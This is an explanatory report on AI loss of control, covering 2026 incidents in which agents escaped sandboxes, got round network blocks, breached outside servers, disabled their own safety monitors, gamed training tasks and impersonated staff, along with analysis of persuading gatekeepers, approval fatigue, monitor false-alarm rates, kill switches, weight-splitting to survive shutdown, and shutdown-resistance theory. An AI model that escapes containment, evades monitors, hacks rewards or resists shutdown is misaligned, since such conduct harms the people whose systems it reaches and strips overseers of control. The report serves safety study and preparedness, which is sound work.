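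Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admits it was a mistake not to ask Epoch AI for permission beforehand. The next morning, it told Epoch AI what was happening, and the two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site, finding new routes when researchers blocked the old ones. They also built a message board in a store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* adds that Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November, and that Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which model the agents used.

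OpenAI's autumn disclosures concerned everyday work as well as tests. In October it revealed that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 18 November it disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions.

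| Incident | Misconfiguration or breach | What people had told the agents to do | Who noticed, and after how long | What the agents reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Both: the package server let agents pass messages to one another, and agents then defeated network controls | Attack a test program through one specified flaw | Hugging Face, within about two days of the first intrusion; OpenAI's alert came 11 days after agents got online | 41 Hugging Face servers, private code and data; an OpenAI research cluster | Stolen data and passwords; both companies had to rebuild systems |
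| OpenAI and the German wiki, May to July | Agents got round a read-only limit | Timed exercises on the web | A moderator, three to seven weeks after the first edits | 4,584 wiki pages | Unwanted edits and attempts to tamper with the site |
| Anthropic's four cases, disclosed July to September | Misconfiguration | Complete hacking tests, at least one with a fictional target | Anthropic disclosed them up to September | Outside accounts, a business's records, machines that installed a package | Personal data read or copied, records deleted, malicious software installed |
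| UK AISI, July | Agents went beyond their scope on the live internet | Solve a hacking challenge | UK AISI's security team, which contained it about an hour after discovery | Real people and organisations, in 19 actions | The most serious attempts failed |
| Trajectory Labs and Gemini, October | Agents had a live connection, and later got round blocks | Find answers that did not exist, and never give up | Epoch AI, within a day | Epoch AI's live website | Staff impersonated; a flood of unwanted requests |

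No one had instructed the agents in any of these cases to leave a sandbox. The table also suggests that developers can't count on being the first to find out, because Hugging Face, a wiki moderator and Epoch AI each noticed agents that someone else was running.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The centre counts reported incidents, and many more people were looking for them after the news from Hugging Face, so part of the rise may be due to increased reporting.

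### Bad sandboxes or capable models?

Some security practitioners attribute these incidents more to the sandboxes than to the models. OpenAI ran an unusually persistent model with its filters off, let supposedly isolated agents share a server that had its own route to the internet, and kept testing after staff had found the agents misusing that server. An ordinary security review might have flagged all of this. OpenAI partly agrees and has since tightened its isolation and its rules for stopping tests. It also concludes that basic measures, such as giving each program as little access as possible, are as vital as ever.

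OpenAI and METR's investigators also see evidence about the models themselves. OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computers had become more common during one training run. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. A stronger sandbox would not remove a habit that training had reinforced.

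Both explanations can be true. Better isolation could have stopped the July attack, and a model less inclined to look for ways around its instructions might have stayed inside the same weak sandbox. How much each factor contributed is harder to determine and varies from case to case.

Anthropic's incidents best support the view that the sandboxes were to blame. If testers tell a model to attack a fictional company and accidentally give it a route to a real one with the same name, the model can do harm by following instructions. SiliconANGLE reported that three Anthropic models had "found a way to exit an isolated sandbox", which would make these incidents breaches, but the Hindustan Times described models that people had mistakenly connected to the internet. Even here, the models' conduct varied, and one backed off after breaking into accounts unrelated to its task.

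UK AISI's figures come closest to a controlled comparison, because seven models faced the same challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining five models took none, in about 87 runs if the 122 runs were divided equally. The environment alone cannot explain that difference, but it may reflect ability more than inclination, since a weaker model might never get far enough to try deceiving a maintainer.

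The German wiki and the Gemini experiment are harder to blame on missing protections against hacking. The exercises on the wiki were not hacking tests, and Gemini 4 Argon was a released model running with its built-in safeguards on. But Trajectory Labs deliberately put its agents under pressure, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how often Gemini does such things in normal use. In the last round, the company moved the agents to an environment with no internet connection, where they could not reach a live website. Some of them still tried to switch off a mock device that appeared to be blocking their access.

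The Mythos model's escape from its sandbox in April is hard to use on either side, because Anthropic has not disclosed the flaw.

The Hugging Face attack supports both readings. The agents got through the package server by finding flaws unknown to its makers, so OpenAI could not have prevented the breach by installing the latest updates. Few earlier models could have done this, and a company that designed its sandbox for those models might reasonably have thought it strong enough. But the flaws were useful to the agents because the server could reach the internet. If OpenAI had kept the server offline and stocked it with packages in advance, taking it over would not have given the agents a direct route to Hugging Face.

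## Could a system get out by persuading or wearing down people?

A person can open most of the boundaries around an AI system, and might do so because the system persuaded them or because they clicked "approve" without reading the request. AI models now change people's opinions in text conversations more than skilled human persuaders do, but nobody has shown that a model can talk a determined guard into breaking a rule. The evidence for inattention is more direct, since 910 of 1,053 people in one test approved a clearly dangerous command.

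### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought they could keep a superhuman AI in sealed hardware, talk to it by text and always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper did not release him. He staked $10 against Nathan Russell in March and $20 against David McFadzean in July.

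Those two games had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and secrecy, but Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper, or by getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore leaves out Vinge's scenario, in which the masters free their prisoner by following advice they do not understand. Getting out that way may well be easier than persuading someone to release the AI knowingly.

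According to two secondary accounts, *AI-box experiment* and *AI-Box Experiment*, Yudkowsky won both games in 2002 and later played three more, after people offered stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first of these three, lost the other two and stopped. Other people have since played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported one game in each role and proposed changes to the rules. Tuxedage later lost two games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another win for the AI player.

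Under the rules, neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that sceptics who read a winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a real AI could use the same argument. For example, the person playing the AI might have argued that a win would make the public take the dangers of AI more seriously. That could sway a gatekeeper who shared the concern, but it would not help a real AI trying to get out.

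It is unclear whether a player is easier to persuade than a real guard. In the online discussion *ai box role plays*, one side argues that a guard should be harder to persuade because the consequences are real. The other side replies that a player can ignore everything in the story to win, whereas a guard might open the box if that seemed to lead to a better outcome. For example, a guard with a sick child might care a great deal about a promised cure.

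The games are evidence against the claim that nobody could be persuaded to let a system out, since a human player persuaded some of the gatekeepers. They don't give a useful estimate of how often this would happen. Even if the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, his three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

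### AI against champion debaters

Much better evidence now exists on a milder kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

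| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

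The debaters chose the subjects, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the improvement from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

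In the fourth experiment, an AI model and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

None of these participants had a rule to break. They risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the most they could give away was £1. A guard has instructions and a job to lose, and knows that the system may be trying to get out. The result closest to a guard's yes-or-no decision is that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Even so, they only changed their answer to a survey. An agent in UK AISI's tests used fake identities to try to win over a real software maintainer, but failed.

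The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading offers limited protection if a guard can open a boundary immediately, because the system needs the guard's agreement only once. A compulsory wait between a request and the decision might help, but the follow-up does not show how much persuasion wears off in a day.

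Limiting the length and speed of a system's messages looks more promising, at least against the advantage measured here. But the limits would make the system less useful to people who need long answers, and judging by these results, it would still be as persuasive to the guard as a well-coached champion debater.

### Approving without reading

A coding agent that asks for permission usually gets it without having to argue. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests. The figure had reached 97 per cent by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them for approval, so they do object when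 they have something they can judge.

Anthropic then directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

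Anthropic was selling the checker and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline also fits earlier research on security warnings, which, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), shows that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat.

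Many requests would be hard to judge even for someone paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than growing trust in the agent.

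Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step. This is sensible if the agent goes wrong gradually, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a folder.

### One genuine alert in a thousand

People who review alerts from monitoring software have a similar problem, even if the software is good. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 0.9 per cent of the harmless actions. The reviewers would get about 9,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alert in 1,000 would be genuine.

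A reviewer who checks 200 alerts a day will see an average of one genuine alert a week, and none in more than a third of weeks. At two minutes per alert, the job takes nearly seven hours a day. Over 250 working days, the reviewer will check 50,000 alerts, about 50 of them genuine. Someone who dismissed every alert would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss all 50. A reviewer who caught genuine alerts at the same 13.6 per cent rate as Anthropic's testers would find about seven.

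Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an early version of its two-stage checker. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The second stage, which checked the flagged actions more carefully, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. For the million actions above, about one alert in 9,000 would be genuine with the first stage alone, and about one in 480 with both. The miss rates are rough, because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous behaviour.

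Dismissed alerts have already caused trouble at AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' alerts as false alarms. The alerts concerned flawed training tasks, including ones that a model could pass by cheating, rather than an agent trying to escape. Dismissing them kept the tasks in use for longer. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the behaviour behind its July incidents. Even an accurate warning is of little use if nobody grasps its importance. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

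### Relying less on one person's judgment

Under a two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two authorised people approve it. As with the layers of a sandbox, the rule helps most when the two are unlikely to fail together. It is weaker if both hear the same argument, or if the second trusts the first's judgment. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could talk secretly to each member, but left them for others to try.

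Two-person rules help less with inattention. Two reviewers who each notice 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would together notice only about 25 per cent, even if their mistakes were independent. They may instead tend to miss the same commands, which would lower that figure. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker missed 116 dangerous commands. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. Adding the testers' judgment to the checker's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

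A second approver also costs another salary and causes delays whenever one of the two is asleep or busy. Delay is dangerous if people need to tighten a restriction quickly, so it makes sense to require more people to loosen a restriction than to tighten it, as the Guillotine design does.

Another precaution is to hide the agent's arguments from whoever approves its actions. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The drawback is that the checker can lack context it needs. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Human approvers could work from a similarly limited record, though they would sometimes refuse a reasonable request because they had not seen the reason for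 it.

Fixed limits block some actions without asking a person to decide. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a series of checks that first block absolutely prohibited actions, then automatically approve low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person. A person who has been persuaded or is tired therefore can't approve a prohibited action. Similarly, no part of the first version of Claude Cowork had the authority to grant an exception to its sandbox.

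A limit that nobody can waive also rules out justified exceptions, and users may respond by turning the protection off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Even the "hard" prohibitions in Anthropic's automatic checker, such as the one against sending secrets outside, apply only to the agent. The user can leave the checker's mode or run the command personally. A limit that no operator can waive therefore has to be enforced somewhere the operator cannot change it.

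Designers can also make tools request approval less often and include more information in each request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do read plans, but a plan can leave out the step that does the damage. Requests could also show which files a command would change and whether the user could undo it, but someone must first find a reliable way to determine this, and longer explanations take longer to read.

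Automatic screening removes the most approval requests. When Anthropic's checker blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer approach, and it returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But the user has to accept the checker's mistakes, including the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it let through in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

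## Can an AI system be switched off once it is running?

People can switch off an AI system that runs on computers they control, as long as they notice the problem and accept losing the work it was doing. Copies on other people's computers are much harder to stop, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can be sure of stopping every copy. A complete stop takes several separate steps rather than a single "kill switch", and if a company takes only the first, the agent may be working again a few minutes later.

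### What a kill switch has to do

Suppose a company's coding agent starts deleting the files it should be repairing. The program that runs the agent passes requests to the model and carries out the replies. Ending that program stops the agent from making new decisions, but scripts the agent has already launched keep running, so the company has to find and end those too.

The company also has to stop new processes from starting. Many data centres use software that restarts any program that fails, and unless someone changes its settings, this software will also restart a program that was shut down in an emergency. The agent may have scheduled a script to run overnight, too.

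Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems, limits what any surviving process can do. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Scribner, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the order to halt holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". The claim is plausible for credentials the product manages, but the agent might also have copied a password from somewhere else or created its own account, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Some systems also accept a temporary pass until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it.

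If the fault is in the model itself, the company also has to block access to the stored weights and clear the copies already loaded into chips. Otherwise, an employee may unknowingly start the same model on another machine. Finding every copy can take a while. After its alert in July, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model involved.

Undoing the agent's changes in other systems usually takes the longest. A backup can restore deleted files, but nobody can unsend an email, and other companies may have to repair their own computers.

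Stopping only some of the agents may achieve little when many work together. The attack on Hugging Face continued even after a large share of the agents had stopped.

### Stopping a single test

A test run is the easiest to switch off, because the developer owns the computers and no customers depend on the result. The engineers on call can stop it on their own. They lose the test's results and the computing time already spent on it. They may also lose evidence, since turning off a machine erases its memory. If they have time, they can instead disconnect the machine and freeze its processes so that investigators can examine them later.

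Deciding to stop an AI system is often harder than stopping it. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. OpenAI now requires the responders to pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule would have required a pause on 27 June, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue, if OpenAI had treated the alert as severe.

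Switching off an agent within 30 minutes of an alert is fast enough to prevent some kinds of damage. At 1 gigabit a second, less than a quarter of a one-terabyte model could be copied out in that time. But even at 1 megabyte a second, an agent could send 1.8 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the private file that agents took in July, and it could send a password almost at once. The alert may also come long after the agent began.

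*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. An automatic stop would remove the delay, but nobody would check for false alarms first. If a monitor wrongly stopped a test once in every 1,000 hours, a team running one test continuously would lose it about every six weeks, which seems tolerable. A company running 500 tests at once would lose one every two hours, and its staff would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

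Neither method helps if the monitor misses the problem. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. Anthropic's headline detection rate of 50 per cent therefore seems to count every attack that the monitor caught at least once. The average detection rate on a single attempt must have been between 23 and 47 per cent. Ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to detect than these attacks, but METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

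### What developers say they would do

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, checked whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published plans for containing a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, such a plan sets out in advance which access staff will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when staff must turn it off completely. Guidelight found little public evidence that the companies had such protocols ready for an emergency.

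OpenAI received the highest score, three out of five, and Anthropic and Meta received the lowest. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) explains that OpenAI got its score partly because it had suspended work, including internal development and training, after security incidents and had described what it would do before restarting. OpenAI had no formal plan that outsiders could identify. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline, and that it has used this process.

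Guidelight used only public material, so a company with a low score may still have an unpublished plan. Google said the assessment did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. Lily Li, a lawyer specialising in privacy and AI, told Inc. Russia's source that companies have a legal reason to be vague, because people could sue for false advertising if a company published a very specific promise and then broke it.

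Companies also have a security reason to keep some details private. In July, OpenAI's agents planned their cheating around a scorer described in a published paper, and a future agent could plan around a published list of alarms. But a company could say who has the authority to stop a model, and what would oblige them to do so, without describing its alarms.

The companies' broader safety policies are often vague on these points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. It judged their measures against loss of control to be "vastly underdeveloped". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, which covers much more than emergency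 stops. They also questioned the industry's reliance on monitoring, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

### Stopping a service with millions of users

A developer can also stop a public service, since customers' requests go to computers that the developer owns or rents. It can refuse new requests while it shuts down the servers, and a cloud company that hosts the model could cut off its part of the service. However, an agent working for a customer may be running scripts on the customer's own computer. Turning off the model stops the agent from making new decisions, but only the customer can end those scripts.

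The stop would also interrupt much harmless work. A software company might only lose a day's progress, but a business that uses agents to handle orders or answer urgent calls could have trouble operating. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow the US government to order such a stop. In response to the Act, Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to design their systems so that business processes survive if an AI supplier has to go offline. Switching to another supplier may work for one company, but that supplier could be overwhelmed if thousands of companies switched at once.

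Developers can reduce this damage by stopping only part of the service. If only agents with internet access are causing trouble, developers can withdraw that access and leave ordinary chat running. If the fault is in a new model, they can return customers to the previous one. These choices depend on knowing the cause, which responders may not have identified in the first hour.

Automatic stops are riskier in a deployed system than in a test. A false alarm would affect millions of people, and anyone who learned how to make harmless agents look dangerous could deliberately shut down the service. Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, which give people time to investigate and are easy to reset. He also recommends that the system disconnect by default if the stop mechanism fails. This is safer for containment, but it means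 that every fault in the mechanism interrupts service for customers.

### When the copy is on someone else's computer

A developer cannot log in to a stranger's computer to shut down a stolen model, so the developer has to identify the computer and persuade its owner to act, or ask a court or government to compel the owner. If the model has just reached one rented server, the cloud company might stop it within minutes by switching that server off, though this would also disrupt any other customers using it. Gruetzemacher calls this early period, when a capable system is operating independently but has no spare copies elsewhere, the self-exfiltration window. After that, shutting the model down requires dealing with many owners, some of whom may not know it is there or may want to keep it.

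Responders to an attack may not know that an AI system is causing it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises on advanced AI, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. Participants considered correct attribution essential to the international response. The organisers chose the length of the delay, so it is not a forecast, but a government that blamed another country in the meantime could make matters much worse.

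A distant copy of an AI system could be easier to stop if it ran on chips that work only with a valid licence. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed such AI chips in 2024. An authority could stop a chip remotely by withdrawing its licence. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need to be much harder to defeat, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use the licensed ones. The millions of chips already in use would still run without a licence.

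### Three last resorts

If a hostile system had spread around the world, governments might consider measures that do not require finding each copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that one country could in principle attempt quickly and without others' agreement. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer found that none was reliable and that each carried enormous uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic side effects.

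| Option | How it might work | What else it would harm | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth | The pulse damages electronics and power grids over a wide area | Medical care, water and food supplies; other countries might take it for an attack | One explosion covers a small part of the world, and some stored copies would probably survive |
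| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer communicate or spread over the network | Payments, deliveries and emergency communications | The internet has no central switch, and a copy can keep running on a disconnected computer |
| Specialised "tool AI" | Programs hunt for the hostile system, or use up the computing power it needs | Ordinary programs on the same computers | The hostile system might win, and the tool could itself become hard to contain |

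In the first option, the part of the pulse that does the most damage to electronics travels in straight lines, so a single explosion 400 kilometres up could reach at most about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. A government would need more than 30 explosions to cover the whole planet. It could instead target only the regions with many data centres, but people there would lose their electricity too.

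A partial internet shutdown is more realistic than a complete one, which Vermeer considered particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI system, though the system would probably continue to spread. The people responding to the emergency would also lose some of their own communications.

Vermeer describes two forms of tool AI for use against a hostile AI system, both still hypothetical. A "hunter-killer" would look for copies of the hostile system and delete them, but Gruetzemacher thinks it might need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and compete for computing power, so that the hostile system either had less to use or revealed itself. Vermeer was unsure that the vermin could compete effectively.

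Vermeer chose options that a single country could carry out, so his verdict does not show that every response would fail. Governments acting together could, for example, ask the owners of large data centres to shut them down one by one. That would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, but governments would have to arrange the necessary cooperation beforehand. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* reports Vermeer's view that people are unprepared for a hostile AI spread across the world.

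### Halting an incident and removing its cause

Even after a successful shutdown, the incident may resume. Gruetzemacher's framework therefore separates containment (halting an incident in progress) from threat neutralisation (removing its cause before anyone restores normal service). OpenAI had a small version of this problem in July, when agents regained control of its package server using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

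Gruetzemacher would halt a large incident by targeting what an AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. He sorts the measures into classes by how much disruption they would cause. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, so a developer can usually carry them out alone. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres or sections of the network. In Class 2, governments would turn off electricity or industrial production across wide areas, which could endanger billions of people.

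The response also depends on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. If trading agents are reacting to one another too quickly, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough, because the problem ends when they are disconnected. A system that intends to resist could adapt to each measure. Gruetzemacher proposes responding to such a system with increasingly severe steps, each approved at a higher level of government and kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

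Verifying a shutdown would be difficult because a copy can survive without running. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports show that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the system. He concedes that a model spread out like this would run very slowly.

The idea also has a weakness, because responders would not have to find every device. If the system divided its weights into 1,000 pieces, removing every copy of any one piece would leave the model incomplete. If responders cleaned 90 per cent of the devices at random, the system would have needed about 70 copies of each piece, or 70,000 devices, for an even chance that at least one copy of every piece survived. More efficient ways of storing spare data would lower that number, but hiding on so many devices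 would still give their owners and security companies many chances to notice.

The surest method is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept this unless the damage was already close to existential. He is more hopeful about preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies to withstand a shutdown. These preparations would save lives and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown while it could still work. Nobody has tested the framework in a real emergency of this size, and it does not address how to detect one.

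### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them gets a complete copy that can run without a connection to the developer. The developer therefore can't stop it by closing an account or turning off a server. The developer and websites that host models can remove their download pages, but this only makes new copies harder to find.

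Once a model's weights have been published, the developer does not know where all the copies are. People pass them on, store them on offline disks and upload them elsewhere under other names. Searching for identical files would miss many copies, because changing even one number in the weights makes a different file, and people often compress or retrain models for ordinary reasons. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, 100 would still have it, and any one of them could publish it again.

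A built-in expiry date would not stop people from running a model once they have a copy of its weights. The weights are only numbers, so the program that runs them would have to check the date, and anyone could remove the check or use a different program. Special chips could block unlicensed models, but people could still use older chips. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

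Governments and companies can still limit what people do with a published model. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which matters most for models too large for a home computer. The owner of a machine can also delete the copy on it. These measures reduce use but don't remove every copy. Some users value that permanence. A business worried that its AI supplier might have to shut down could keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup, because no one else could switch it off.

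## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

Most leading models of 2026 usually stop when they receive a clear, verifiable request, but none of the seven in one large test did so every time. A developer can end a process on its own computers without the model's cooperation. Cooperation still matters, because a capable agent with a reason to keep running could make itself harder to stop before anyone gives the order. Theorists have long argued that almost any goal would give an agent such a reason. They have proposed several ways to remove it, each with a known gap.

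### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) pairs this with a reply from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to value its own life. The coding agent has the same reason to stay on until its repair passes the tests.

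A machine cannot work while it is off, but this alone does not show that it would resist being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on must serve those goals overall. A robot that wants both to bring coffee and to respect its owner's wishes may serve its goals better by stopping when asked. To support fears of a global catastrophe, the argument must also hold when staying on would cause one, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

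Because of these gaps, an agent that is neither hostile nor uncaring could still disregard a request to shut down if it ranks that request below its task.

Some researchers have tried to avoid assuming particular goals by counting how many possible goals would favor shutdown. Suppose an agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or settle permanently into one of nine other states. If training has left every way of assigning rewards to these ten outcomes equally likely, shutdown has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best outcome, and adding more alternatives lowers that chance. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a result of this kind in 2023 for agents that care enough about the distant future, building on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

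Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the rewards are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will apply the same lesson to an albino snake, because training teaches it general features of situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Turner's work, that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. Both objections are persuasive for situations that resemble the training data. Shutdown requests might not resemble it, and Thorstad agrees that developers could sensibly include more of them in training.

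### Corrigibility and the trouble with indifference

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues described the kind of system they would want instead, and called it corrigible. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system meets four conditions:

1. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
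4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

One simple approach is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose the coding agent values a finished repair at 10 and being shut down at 0. Its designers add a bonus of 10 that the agent receives only if someone shuts it down. Both outcomes are now worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the switch.

But the agent gains nothing by maintaining the switch either. If the switch breaks and the agent would lose 0.1 in work by fixing it, the agent leaves it broken. If removing the switch would save 0.1, the agent removes it. A bonus set slightly too high, at 11, would give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group could at best produce an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason of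 its own to meet the third and fourth conditions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent with a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, tell the human its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is not certain what that is.

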